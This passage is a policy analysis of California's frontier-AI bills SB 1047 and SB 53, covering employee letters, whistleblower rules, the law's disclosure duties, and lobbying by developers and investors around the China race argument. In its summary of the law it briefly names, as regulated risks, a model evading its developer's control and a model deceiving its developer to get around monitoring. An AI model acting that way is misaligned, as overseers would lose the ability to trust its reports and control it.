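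This risk is also the reason to take the 37 seriously. They were publicly opposing the people who decided their pay and promotion, and many AI company employees hold shares that would fall in value if a law crippled the business. Signing was therefore against their own interests, at least for those who gave their names. Former employees had less to fear by September 2024, and signers from Anthropic and xAI had little to fear because their chief executives had already publicly supported the bill.

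Beliefs, like money, can bias a witness. Kokotajlo believes that advanced AI could contribute to human extinction, and someone who believes that may support almost any restriction on AI companies and care little about lost shares. Fortune (2024) reported in August that critics saw the same outlook behind SB 1047 and the research on catastrophic risk. They noted that groups tied to effective altruism, a movement that has made AI risk one of its main causes, had funded much of the research and backed the bill. The argument has continued, and Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, reported that OpenAI's Jason Kwon and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had accused some safety advocates of serving themselves or billionaire backers.

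The critics are right that if most of the signers shared a set of beliefs before they read the bill, a hundred signatures are much weaker evidence than a hundred separate judgements. But shared beliefs are not enough to dismiss a factual claim such as "our company can run these tests", which OpenAI, Google or Meta could have rebutted in detail. The signers' estimate of the danger, which depends on forecasts, is much easier to discount than their account of what their colleagues do at work.

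Former employees may also hold grudges. Saunders and Kokotajlo accused OpenAI of fearmongering in a letter that the bill's sponsors used in their campaign. The sponsors reposted it as *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024) and later offered journalists interviews with Saunders. A legislator should read the letter as advocacy, much like a letter from a trade association. But several of its charges can be assessed without trusting the writers' motives. OpenAI acknowledged the exit agreements, and anyone can compare the voluntary commitments with the bill. The account of the India incident depends more on the word of former employees.

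### From the letters to whistleblower law

The employees changed SB 1047 but failed to get it signed. On 18 June 2024, two weeks after the "Right to Warn" letter, the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened their analysis of the bill by quoting the letter's first three paragraphs, though they misdated it and attributed it entirely to OpenAI employees. The bill already barred developers from punishing employees who told the attorney general that a company was breaking its rules. Senator Wiener agreed to expand that protection, and by August it also covered employees who reported that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This addressed the letter's complaint that the law protected only people who reported illegal activity.

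Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, told The Markup that she had helped add the whistleblower protections because insiders said punitive nondisclosure agreements had silenced them. The large companies hardly resisted. The Markup found that Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about whistleblowers in their lengthy letters to lawmakers. Anthropic, however, asked that the protections not cover contractors.

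The veto left AI employees with what the National Law Review called a "piecemeal" set of federal and state protections. When Wiener introduced SB 53 in 2025, he began with the least disputed parts of the old bill. That April, the Senate Judiciary Committee described SB 53 as containing only whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. The committee had received no opposition, and another committee had passed the bill 13 to 0.

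That version protected employees who reported a "critical risk", defined as a foreseeable risk that a model would kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It also protected employees who reported that a developer had misled others about how it managed such risks. Developers would have to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reported a concern. In a lawsuit, an employee would have to show only that speaking up had contributed to the punishment. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

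Wiener's bill gave the "Right to Warn" signers only part of what they had asked for. It protected reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and managers with power to act, but not public criticism of a company or reports to an independent organisation. The sponsors argued that the internal reporting channel would impose little burden because OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had one. By July, the bill also required large developers to publish safety protocols, and trade associations were opposing it.

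Whistleblower rules passed the early committees easily, which suggests that employees were most persuasive about their own working conditions, where they were the best witnesses and the remedy put little burden on companies. This doesn't help to judge the race objection, because the rules don't delay training or a release, so companies had little reason to invoke China against them.

### Staff statements after 2024

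Employees seem to have dissented publicly less often in the debates over later state laws, probably because they had less to dissent from. SB 53 required much less than SB 1047 would have, and its strongest provisions for employees were in the bill from the start.

The largest staff statement since then was "Pacing the Frontier", which employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing AI development if that became necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that they did not ask any company to slow down at the time. The signers included Amodei,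 OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

The 2026 statement had about ten times as many signatories as the one on SB 1047, but signing it took less courage because senior executives had signed too. It also gives some support to the reasoning behind the race objection. Experts told Nolan that a laboratory that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals, which is why the companies wanted rules that bound everyone. That reasoning applies much less to the state laws, which do not require developers to slow down.

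## California's SB 53, signed in 2025

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law requires developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks but lets them choose the methods. In the seven weeks before the signing, OpenAI sent him a version of the China race argument and Anthropic endorsed the bill. It is doubtful that Anthropic's endorsement defeated that argument, because Newsom's staff had already helped negotiate the final text when the company announced its support.

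### The governor's working group

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three academics to lead a group advising him on frontier AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. On *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI law, Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener (2025) discuss how the group shaped SB 53. Wiener recalled that two of the group's members had opposed SB 1047 and one had been more sympathetic.

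The group published its final report on 17 June 2025. It recommended that developers publish their safety practices and risk assessments and report serious incidents. It also favoured outside evaluation and broader protection for whistleblowers. The group compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which hid their knowledge that smoking causes cancer. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out that most of the recommendations resembled the bill Newsom had vetoed, except that the group hardly discussed legal liability.

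Wiener kept SB 53 to whistleblower protection and the public computing cluster until he saw what the group would recommend in its report. He described SB 1047 as a "liability law" that "didn't fly", so he made SB 53 a "transparency law". The group did not endorse any bill, but Newsom had commissioned its advice, so it would be awkward for him to veto a bill that followed it.

Anthropic has since announced that Cuéllar will join as its first chief global affairs officer. The appointment does not show that he favoured the company in 2025, though people who think the law suits Anthropic can fairly raise it.

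### What the law requires

SB 53 covers every developer above the usual computing threshold but places heavier duties on large frontier developers. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the duties in an analysis for a hearing on 11 September.

SB 53 centers on "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

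A large frontier developer has to write and publish a safety framework, and it has to comply with it. The framework must explain:

- how the company decides whether a model's capabilities are dangerous
- what it does to reduce the risks
- how it uses outside assessors
- how it protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft
- how it manages models that only its own staff use

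The company must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these measures.

A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. A smaller company's report contains little more than the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The "system cards" that many laboratories already publish with their models can serve as the report. Companies may redact trade secrets and anything that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and why.

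Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as deaths or injuries after a theft of model weights. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke such deception. Large developers must also send the office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

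The whistleblower rules are narrower than the ones Wiener proposed at the start of the year. They protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, this leaves out thousands of other staff as well as contractors. The law does cover reports made before any harm, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The newspaper is wrong to describe it as protecting people only after harm has happened. Most of the people who signed the 2024 statements about SB 1047 probably did other jobs, so the law would not protect them.

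The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. SB 1047's maximum for a first violation would have been about $10 million for the cheapest model that bill covered. SB 53's penalty is easier to incur, since a company can be fined for a missing document even if nobody has been hurt. The law does not require audits or ban risky releases, and Wiener's office says it creates no new liability for harm caused by AI.

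A law like this seems unlikely to slow a developer down much. The transparency report is due when the model comes out, so there is no waiting period, and the release doesn't need state approval. Any delay would most likely come from a company's duty to comply with its own framework, and the company may respond by promising less.

### The text between July and September

On 8 July Wiener added the working group's main ideas to SB 53. He called the result "a working draft" and asked for comments, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Politico reported that month that he had also written to several AI companies asking for "feedback and suggestions to improve this bill". Encode AI, a sponsor of the bill, was already saying publicly that the new text only codified promises that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made.

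In late August, Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) described Wiener as still negotiating with opponents in the technology industry while trying to win over the governor. Legislators made substantial cuts to the bill in those weeks. The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed it on 29 August, and the Assembly amended it on 2 and 5 September.

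| Provision | July text | Text of 5 September |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Removed |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Changes to which developers the law covers | The attorney general could make them by regulation | The Department of Technology advises the Legislature each year |
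| Risk assessments of internally used models | Public | Confidential |
| Contractors who blow the whistle | Protected | Not protected |

Nobody has published a full account of who requested which changes to SB 53. Adam Billen of Encode told legislators that the last round of changes came from negotiations with the governor's administration and affected groups. Wiener's staff told the San Francisco Public Press that he had held discussions with TechNet, a trade association, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance" on the bill. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* links to a Politico article that said the changes appeared to include input from OpenAI and others.

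SB 53 met two of Anthropic's requests that SB 1047 had not, by setting a 15-day deadline for incident reports and excluding contractors from the whistleblower rules. It also let developers write their own frameworks and penalised dishonesty, as Anthropic had proposed in 2024, but it left out the liability for poor frameworks that the company had also proposed.

### OpenAI's letter and Anthropic's endorsement

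Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom on 11 August, while the July text was still current. His letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), did not name SB 53 but was obviously about it. He asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it signed a "parallel regulatory framework" or a safety agreement with a federal agency. His example of a framework was the European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps companies show they are following the EU's AI Act. His example of an agency was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed U.S. AI Safety Institute.

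Anthropic published its endorsement on 8 September, three days after the final amendments. The two documents address the premises of the race objection differently, and Anthropic's leaves some of them unanswered.

| Premise | OpenAI, 11 August | Anthropic, 8 September |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | "Inconsistent standards" burden American companies; no estimate | The bill formalises what leading developers already do |
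| Delay | Regulations that impeded "rapid innovation" would have hurt the Space Race | Developers already work this way "while vigorously competing" |
| Escape | Chinese companies are unlikely to obey state laws | No answer |
| Security | "US-led democratic AI" must prevail | Shares the aim of "maintaining America's AI leadership" |
| Federal action | European or federal commitments should count as compliance | Federal rules would be best, but AI will not wait for Washington |

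Lehane made the China race argument more fully than OpenAI had in its 2024 letter on SB 1047. He wrote that Chinese companies "will benefit from regulations that burden their US competitors with inconsistent standards". He asked Newsom to imagine how hard the Space Race would have been if regulations had burdened California's aerospace industry.

Lehane's argument is weakest on the burden of California's rules. He complained of inconsistency between different sets of rules, which is the patchwork argument. But a few paragraphs earlier he had told Newsom that the European code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California", and that OpenAI intended to sign it. If OpenAI can accept the European requirements without losing to China, similar requirements from California are unlikely to make the difference. OpenAI could rightly reply that doing similar paperwork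 twice, under different definitions and deadlines, is wasteful, but that is a much smaller complaint than losing a technological race.

Lehane's remedy would also have removed most of what SB 53 was for. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, explains that companies disclose their safety plans privately to a European agency, whereas SB 53 makes them publish the plans. A company that chose the European route would not have had to disclose anything publicly to Californians. The agreements with CAISI are voluntary, so a company could have qualified through a commitment it was free to withdraw. Lehane had a stronger argument that federal experts with access to classified information can run tests that a state can't, but SB 53 doesn't require the state to run any tests.

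Lehane was partly right that Chinese developers could escape state law. California would struggle to collect a fine from a company in Hangzhou that ignored it, whatever the law says. But he did not mention the rules that Chinese developers face at home.

Some of the criticism came from current and former OpenAI staff. Transformer quotes Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work there, as saying it was "very disingenuous" for the company to pose as a champion of federal leadership when it had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation. An unnamed OpenAI employee wrote in a private post that they were "concerned about the vibes of what we've been putting out". Neither remark is about China, but both suggest that people close to OpenAI did not take the letter entirely at face value.

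Anthropic answered concerns about cost and delay by naming Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies that had adopted similar approaches, a factual claim that any of them could have denied. Dario Amodei told KQED that Anthropic did this testing while being "a profitable and fast-growing company" and that other large companies could do the same. Anthropic later became the first major company to publish a plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan came out on 19 December, less than two weeks before the law took effect, which fits Anthropic's claim that most of the work already existed.

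Anthropic's endorsement did not run much against its own interests. By its own account the law would add little to its burden, and the "level playing field" it wanted meant that rivals with weaker practices would have to catch up or admit to the gap. Anthropic argued that without the law competition would tempt laboratories to cut back their safety programmes, which is plausible but also convenient for a company that sells itself on safety. It did ask for further rules, including more detail about tests and a power for regulators to update requirements. Those would add to its own duties, though asking for rules that were not under consideration committed it to nothing. Critics accused Anthropic of regulatory capture after the signing, but its motives do not determine whether the major laboratories already did most of what the law requires, as it claimed.

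Anthropic did not say that China was a minor concern or that Chinese developers would face equal burdens. A legislator who believed both documents could conclude that the law would impose little burden and that the race with China was urgent.

### Supporters, opponents and silent companies

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) lists the bill's supporters and opponents. It names more than fifty supporters, though Encode appears three times under slightly different names. The supporters include unions, children's groups, AI safety organisations, the University of California and a few small AI companies, such as Elicit. Anthropic is the only frontier developer among them.

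Five business groups, including the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, registered outright opposition. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA, TechNet and the Insights Association were listed as "oppose unless amended." Google, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft do not appear on either side. The staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments.

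In a joint letter, the California Chamber, CCIA and TechNet cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small developers can build powerful and risky models, and complained that the bill's $500 million threshold exempted such developers. The working group's report had made the same point about thresholds based on company size. The race argument holds that a law does too much to American companies, but here the associations objected that the bill did too little about companies like DeepSeek. They also worried that "foreign adversaries" might steal the confidential risk summaries from the state. They asked for 60 days to correct violations and called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive. They thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements", and in the passages that the committee reproduced they did not claim that the bill would help China catch up.

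Meta moved the furthest from its 2024 position. Before the signing, its spokesman Jim Cullinan told TechCrunch that Meta supported regulation that balanced guardrails with innovation and that SB 53 was "a step in that direction" (*Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*). After the signing, Meta called the law "a positive step", and OpenAI said it was "pleased" that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). Neither company had openly championed the bill.

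Their trade associations were less accommodating. Lima-Strong notes that CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, which count some of these companies as members, called on Newsom to veto SB 53. In October, CCIA (2025) was still worried that SB 53 and another new AI law would together harm innovation. Meta's own position was milder than that of the groups that lobby for companies like it. This gap between members and associations is probably better evidence of how much the bill would hurt companies than Anthropic's endorsement is, because Meta and OpenAI had no reputation for supporting state regulation to protect.

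### The hearing and the final votes

On 11 September SB 53 went back to the Assembly's privacy committee because it had changed so much. Nobody mentions China in CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The opponents spoke briefly. Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce thanked Wiener for his work and referred the committee to her letter.

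Two Republicans came close to arguing that AI development could escape the law. Diane Dixon, the vice-chair, asked whether "nefarious actors from someplace in the world" with less than $500 million in revenue would go unnoticed. Wiener said that smaller developers had lighter duties and that people can break any law. Joe Patterson asked how California would apply the law to companies outside the state. Wiener answered that it applied to anyone doing business in California and so did not disadvantage Californian companies. That is a good reply to the fear that developers would leave for Texas, but only a partial reply to the fear about China, because a Chinese laboratory can release a model for anyone to download without having any business in California worth protecting.

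Dixon also asked why the large platforms were not taking a position. "I can't speak for them," Wiener said. Anthropic's lobbyist had stated the company's support in a single sentence a few minutes earlier, but neither Dixon nor Wiener mentioned it. If the endorsement had become an important argument inside the Legislature, Wiener would probably have used it here. He relied instead on the voluntary commitments, telling Dixon that the companies had "all committed to take safety steps" and that the bill asked them to be open about it.

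The committee passed the bill 12 to 1. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Assembly passed it 59 to 7 on 12 September and that the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 29 to 8 the next day.

The votes on SB 1047 provide a rough comparison. Senate support had barely changed from the final 30 to 9 vote on that bill, but in the Assembly SB 53 received eleven more yes votes and nine fewer no votes. The committee votes on SB 53 before Anthropic's endorsement were 12 to 0, 10 to 0 and 11 to 1, so the endorsement had little resistance to overcome there. Newsom, not the Legislature, needed persuading, since the Legislature had been willing to pass a much tougher bill in 2024.

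### Evidence that the endorsement counted

Reporters thought Anthropic's endorsement would help the bill. KQED called it "a big win" for Wiener and wrote that it might help convince Newsom. TechCrunch's *Why California's SB 53 might provide a meaningful check* gave the bill better odds than SB 1047, partly because of Anthropic's support and partly because the bill focused on big companies. These forecasts came from reporters who follow the subject closely, but none cited anyone in the governor's office.

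Wiener plainly valued his partnership with Anthropic. He said the company had shown "it's possible to lead on both responsible practices and product performance", a direct answer to the claim that safety rules hold American companies back. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told KQED the company was proud to have helped Wiener "bring industry to the table". Both men had an interest in making the partnership sound important.

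*Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) cites the expert report and the absence of national standards, but does not mention China, Anthropic or any other company. It lists national security among the things the law will help the state protect, whereas OpenAI had presented national security as a reason for regulatory restraint. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) quotes Wiener and the working group's three leaders but nobody from a developer. The leaders wanted AI policy to keep "America at the forefront of technology", which suggests they had the race in mind.

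Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who had opposed SB 1047, told Transformer before the endorsement that he was about 75 percent confident SB 53 would become law by the end of September. This also suggests that the endorsement didn't have a large effect on the outcome.

Anthropic may have influenced SB 53 more before its 8 September endorsement than through it. Its technical assistance could have helped Wiener write duties that a laboratory could perform, and its support may have reassured Newsom's staff in private. Newsom's signing message doesn't mention this, but officials seldom explain such things there, so the omission is weak evidence. Influence on the drafting would have made the bill milder and easier to sign, without necessarily making the governor doubt the China race objection. OpenAI had put that objection to him in full, and he signed anyway. His message doesn't reveal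 whether he thought OpenAI was wrong about China or only that this bill was too light to affect the race.

### A weaker bill, the governor's experts and Congress

The simplest explanation for the signature is that SB 53 asked for much less than SB 1047. By September the companies that had fought the earlier bill had little left to oppose, and the committee's staff described SB 53 as taking "a very light-touch approach". KQED made the same judgement in its headline, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. The lighter demands also explain why Meta softened and Google stayed off the lists, while Anthropic's endorsement does not. Still, Transformer heard that companies were complaining in Wiener's office about paperwork and trade secrets, and months later Semafor's *California Sen. Wiener on a new AI bill* described the industry as having largely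 opposed the law.

The report by the governor's experts explains the signing nearly as well, and the two explanations are compatible. Encode AI (2025) and 22 other groups wrote to Newsom on 24 September, matching each main part of SB 53 to a recommendation in the report. They did not dwell on where the bill departed from it. The experts had stressed outside evaluation, warned against thresholds based on company size, and wanted broad whistleblower protection. The August and September amendments removed the audits, raised the revenue threshold and excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections. Newsom therefore signed the parts of the report that the large companies could accept. The report gave him a reason to sign that did not depend on any company's opinion, and a way to explain the change since his veto.

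Besides the report, Newsom cited federal inaction as a reason for signing SB 53. He called the law a model for others "in the absence of a comprehensive federal AI policy framework", and the US Senate had dropped a proposal to block state AI laws that summer. Congress had not regulated frontier AI in 2024 either, but Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that year. By 2025 he had less confidence in the federal agencies. In his veto message he had pointed to guidance that the U.S. AI Safety Institute was developing, but a year later he wrote as if there was nothing to wait for.

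Newsom also gave OpenAI part of what it had asked for on federal rules. The law lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as California's, and Newsom promised further alignment if Congress adopted standards that matched or exceeded the state's. Compliance with the European code did not qualify, and a company that signed an agreement with CAISI would still have to publish its framework. OpenAI had warned in August that inconsistent state standards would help China, but it welcomed the law once it had this narrower way to align state and federal requirements.

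## Investors and startup founders on both sides

Venture capital firms opposed state frontier AI laws more uniformly than developers did. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the startup accelerator Y Combinator and the investors' national association all opposed SB 1047, and about thirty New York investors raised similar objections to that state's RAISE Act. A few startups and individual investors supported the laws, including two with a financial interest in Anthropic. In 2026 the dispute moved into elections, and the two sides spent about $27 million on one congressional primary in Manhattan.

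### The investors' letters

More than 140 startup founders signed Y Combinator's June 2024 letter, which warned that SB 1047 "could gravely harm California's ability to retain its AI talent", according to *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* lists their other complaints: liability for other people's misuse of a model, a computing threshold that would soon be out of date, vague terms, and a "kill switch" that could amount to a ban on open-source AI. The founders also worried that competitors outside California would escape the law, creating "a massive incentive to move this innovation out of California". The passages that reporters and Senator Wiener quoted do not mention China.

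a16z began its own campaign the same month. Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, objected on the firm's behalf that developers would be liable for what other people did with their models. The firm also published an open letter saying that the bill would stifle open-source AI, Fortune reported.

On 1 July, Wiener (2024) answered both firms in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He wrote that developers couldn't go to jail for failing to foresee misuse, because perjury means knowingly lying under oath. He said the $100 million training-cost threshold exempted startups, and that a large laboratory couldn't escape the bill by moving to Austin. He had first approached Y Combinator in 2023, and he complained that neither firm had yet sent a detailed proposal for improving the bill.

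These corrections were mostly sound, but Wiener made one error that favoured his side. He wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. The bill then also let the state act before any harm occurred, and Anthropic asked that month for limits on that power. Wiener did not mention China either. At the start of July, the two sides were still arguing about whether companies would leave California.

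a16z brought China into the correspondence a month later. On 2 August its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, told Wiener that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up to the most advanced American AI models", which made this "the worst time" to burden the industry. a16z (2024) predicted that the bill would "weaken the United States' position as the global leader in technology". That is closer to the full race objection than the trade associations came, and it came from a firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers. But Ramaswamy's evidence on China was a newspaper report that the gap was closing. He did not explain how much faster SB 1047 would close it, or discuss the rules that Chinese developers face at home.

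Much of the letter undercuts the race objection. Ramaswamy argued that legal costs would end up "handicapping entrepreneurs and open source projects to the benefit of big tech". By that argument, the bill would hurt small American companies and help large ones, including some of those competing most directly with China. He also argued that California could not regulate conduct outside its borders, so developers could avoid the bill "by moving out of state". If he was right, the bill would harm California, not the United States as a whole. He listed China among the places that might attract developers, which is hard to believe because a laboratory that moved there would be subject to Chinese security assessments.

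a16z had a better argument about startups. Several companies in its portfolio had raised well over $100 million to train models, so Wiener's threshold did not obviously exclude them. Ramaswamy added that such companies spend most of their money on computing and have little left for lawyers. He also objected that the bill set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, which could have exposed a small company that adapted someone else's large model. The final text set a minimum of $10 million. His prediction that growth in computing would soon sweep in "a large number of startups" was weaker. A model had to pass both the computing threshold and the cost threshold, so one that became cheap to train would not have been covered.

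The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) appealed to American leadership in two letters against SB 1047 without naming China. On 6 August, NVCA (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that the bill could "undermine America's global leadership in AI". In September, NVCA (2024) asked Newsom for a veto, warning that regulatory inconsistency and liability would push innovation "outside of California and our nation". Both letters also mentioned the state's finances. The August letter noted that California's AI startups had raised $159 billion since 2020 and that the state, which was running a deficit, relied heavily on capital gains taxes. The association seems to have used an old draft of the bill. It objected to a requirement to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, but the June version had already replaced this with "reasonable assurance", so its objections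 are weak evidence of what the bill would have cost by August.

Investors also had private access to the governor. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, a hostile commentary, reports that a16z had hired Newsom's confidant Jason Kinney as a lobbyist, and describes the investor Ron Conway as a major Democratic donor close to both Newsom and Pelosi. Investors' private conversations with the governor may have mattered more than their letters, but these connections don't prove that investors caused the veto.

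Conway also signed the New York investors' letter of 29 May 2025, which Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025) reproduced. Ten of the roughly thirty signatories came from Union Square Ventures. The signatories told legislative leaders that the RAISE bill would damage "New York's competitiveness in attracting and retaining AI companies" and that other states and countries would likely benefit. They did not mention China or American leadership.

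The New York investors explained how a delay would happen, which the California letters mostly failed to do. The bill then required annual outside audits, and few qualified auditors existed, so developers might have to wait for one. The investors also argued that an untested auditing industry would gain "immense power to dictate product development". Their account of the delay is plausible, but the enacted law does not require audits, so their most specific argument about delay no longer applies.

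### Startups that supported the laws

Simon Last, a co-founder of the productivity software company Notion, wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both chambers on 16 August 2024 to support SB 1047. Notion (2024) said it "would not face any new burdens" and was not worried about indirect effects from regulating its suppliers. Last argued that the bill would help companies like his, because a business that builds on someone else's model cannot make that model safe by itself, and a disaster would damage customers' trust in every AI product. He also thought the law would strengthen California's position as a global technology leader, the opposite of what the investors predicted.

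His letter is good evidence against the claim that the bill would hurt startups indirectly, because Notion was in the position the investors described. It is weak evidence about the burden on developers, because Notion relied on other companies' models and the bill's duties would not have applied to it. The bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, also named Imbue and Magic.Dev among supporting startups "developing or using AI" but did not give the startups' reasons.

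A few more founders supported SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted Steve Newman, who has co-founded eight technology startups, and Darius Emrani, whose company Scorecard serves people building AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Emrani compared the bill to the transparency that he said had made self-driving cars safer. Among those quoted, the closest to an investor was the chief executive of Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that has also invested in companies. He said that "smart guardrails don't slow innovation".

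No organised group of investors appears to have supported a state frontier AI law, so legislators heard only opposition from such groups. Investors were therefore less divided than developers, since a developer that the laws would bind broke with its rivals.

Opposition from some investors and founders doesn't mean that most opposed the laws. Y Combinator's 140 signatories were equal to about 3 percent of the 4,200 California AI startups in the NVCA's count. Startups exempt from a law also have little reason to campaign for it, while founders who fear losing access to open models have a reason to campaign against it.

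### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, a White House adviser and venture capitalist, accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Sacks also warned that a patchwork of state rules could make the United States lose the AI race, and called China "our chief global competition". Sacks's colleague Sriram Krishnan, a former a16z partner, accused safety groups of using their influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country". Elon Musk, who had supported SB 1047 a year earlier, endorsed Sacks in a one-word post.

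Reid Hoffman, a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, which has invested in Anthropic, defended the company. He called it "one of the good guys" and said that it, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI were trying to deploy AI thoughtfully. In the posts Nolan quoted, Hoffman did not defend any state law or explain why the accusation of regulatory capture was wrong, so he hardly counts as an investor who supported regulation.

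Amodei published a statement on 21 October complaining of "inaccurate claims" about Anthropic's policies. He stressed that he agreed with Vice President JD Vance that AI should help people in fields such as medicine. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the month before, it had already told KQED that it did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition".

Sacks's charge doesn't fit SB 53 well if he meant that Anthropic wanted to burden smaller companies. The law's thresholds spare those companies its heaviest duties, and Encode (2025) told Newsom that it "narrowly covers the very largest companies". Legislators had raised the revenue threshold before Anthropic endorsed the bill, so the company backed a version that spared more of its smaller competitors. The law places the same duties on Anthropic as on Google and Meta, which are far richer.

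Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported SB 1047, pointed out that opponents had called the 2024 bill a plot by the big AI companies, yet OpenAI, Meta and Google all fought it. This is a good answer to the charge against large developers as a group, but it doesn't clear Anthropic, because one company can seek an advantage that its largest rivals resist.

The narrower charge that SB 53 favours Anthropic, by requiring everyone to do largely what Anthropic already does, is more plausible. Complying probably costs Anthropic very little. Nobody appears to have published a figure, but Anthropic has since given a group that campaigns for AI regulation nearly fifty times Rinehart's highest estimate of the first-year cost of complying with the more demanding RAISE bill.

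Sacks could therefore fairly say that Anthropic gave up little by endorsing such a light law. But his two complaints, that the law hurts Anthropic's competitors and that it could help China beat America, both require it to burden someone heavily. He could reply that many such laws would together be a heavy burden, but that is the patchwork argument, and it would apply whatever Anthropic's motives were.

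Anthropic's political position harmed it more than complying with the law did. The position drew public attacks from the White House and may have provoked the company's opponents into organising. Adam Kovacevich, founder of the Chamber of Progress, told Fortune that the industry's main super PAC would probably not exist without Anthropic's efforts to advance state laws.

### Two networks of super PACs

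Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, is also a donor. The group announced that it would oppose policies that helped China overtake the United States in AI, which made the race objection a criterion for its campaign spending.

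According to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), Leading the Future copied a cryptocurrency super PAC's strategy of building a huge fund, punishing candidates who favour unwelcome regulation and rewarding friends in both parties. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports that the group planned to spend $125 million in 2026. The group says it supports AI regulation if Congress takes the lead.

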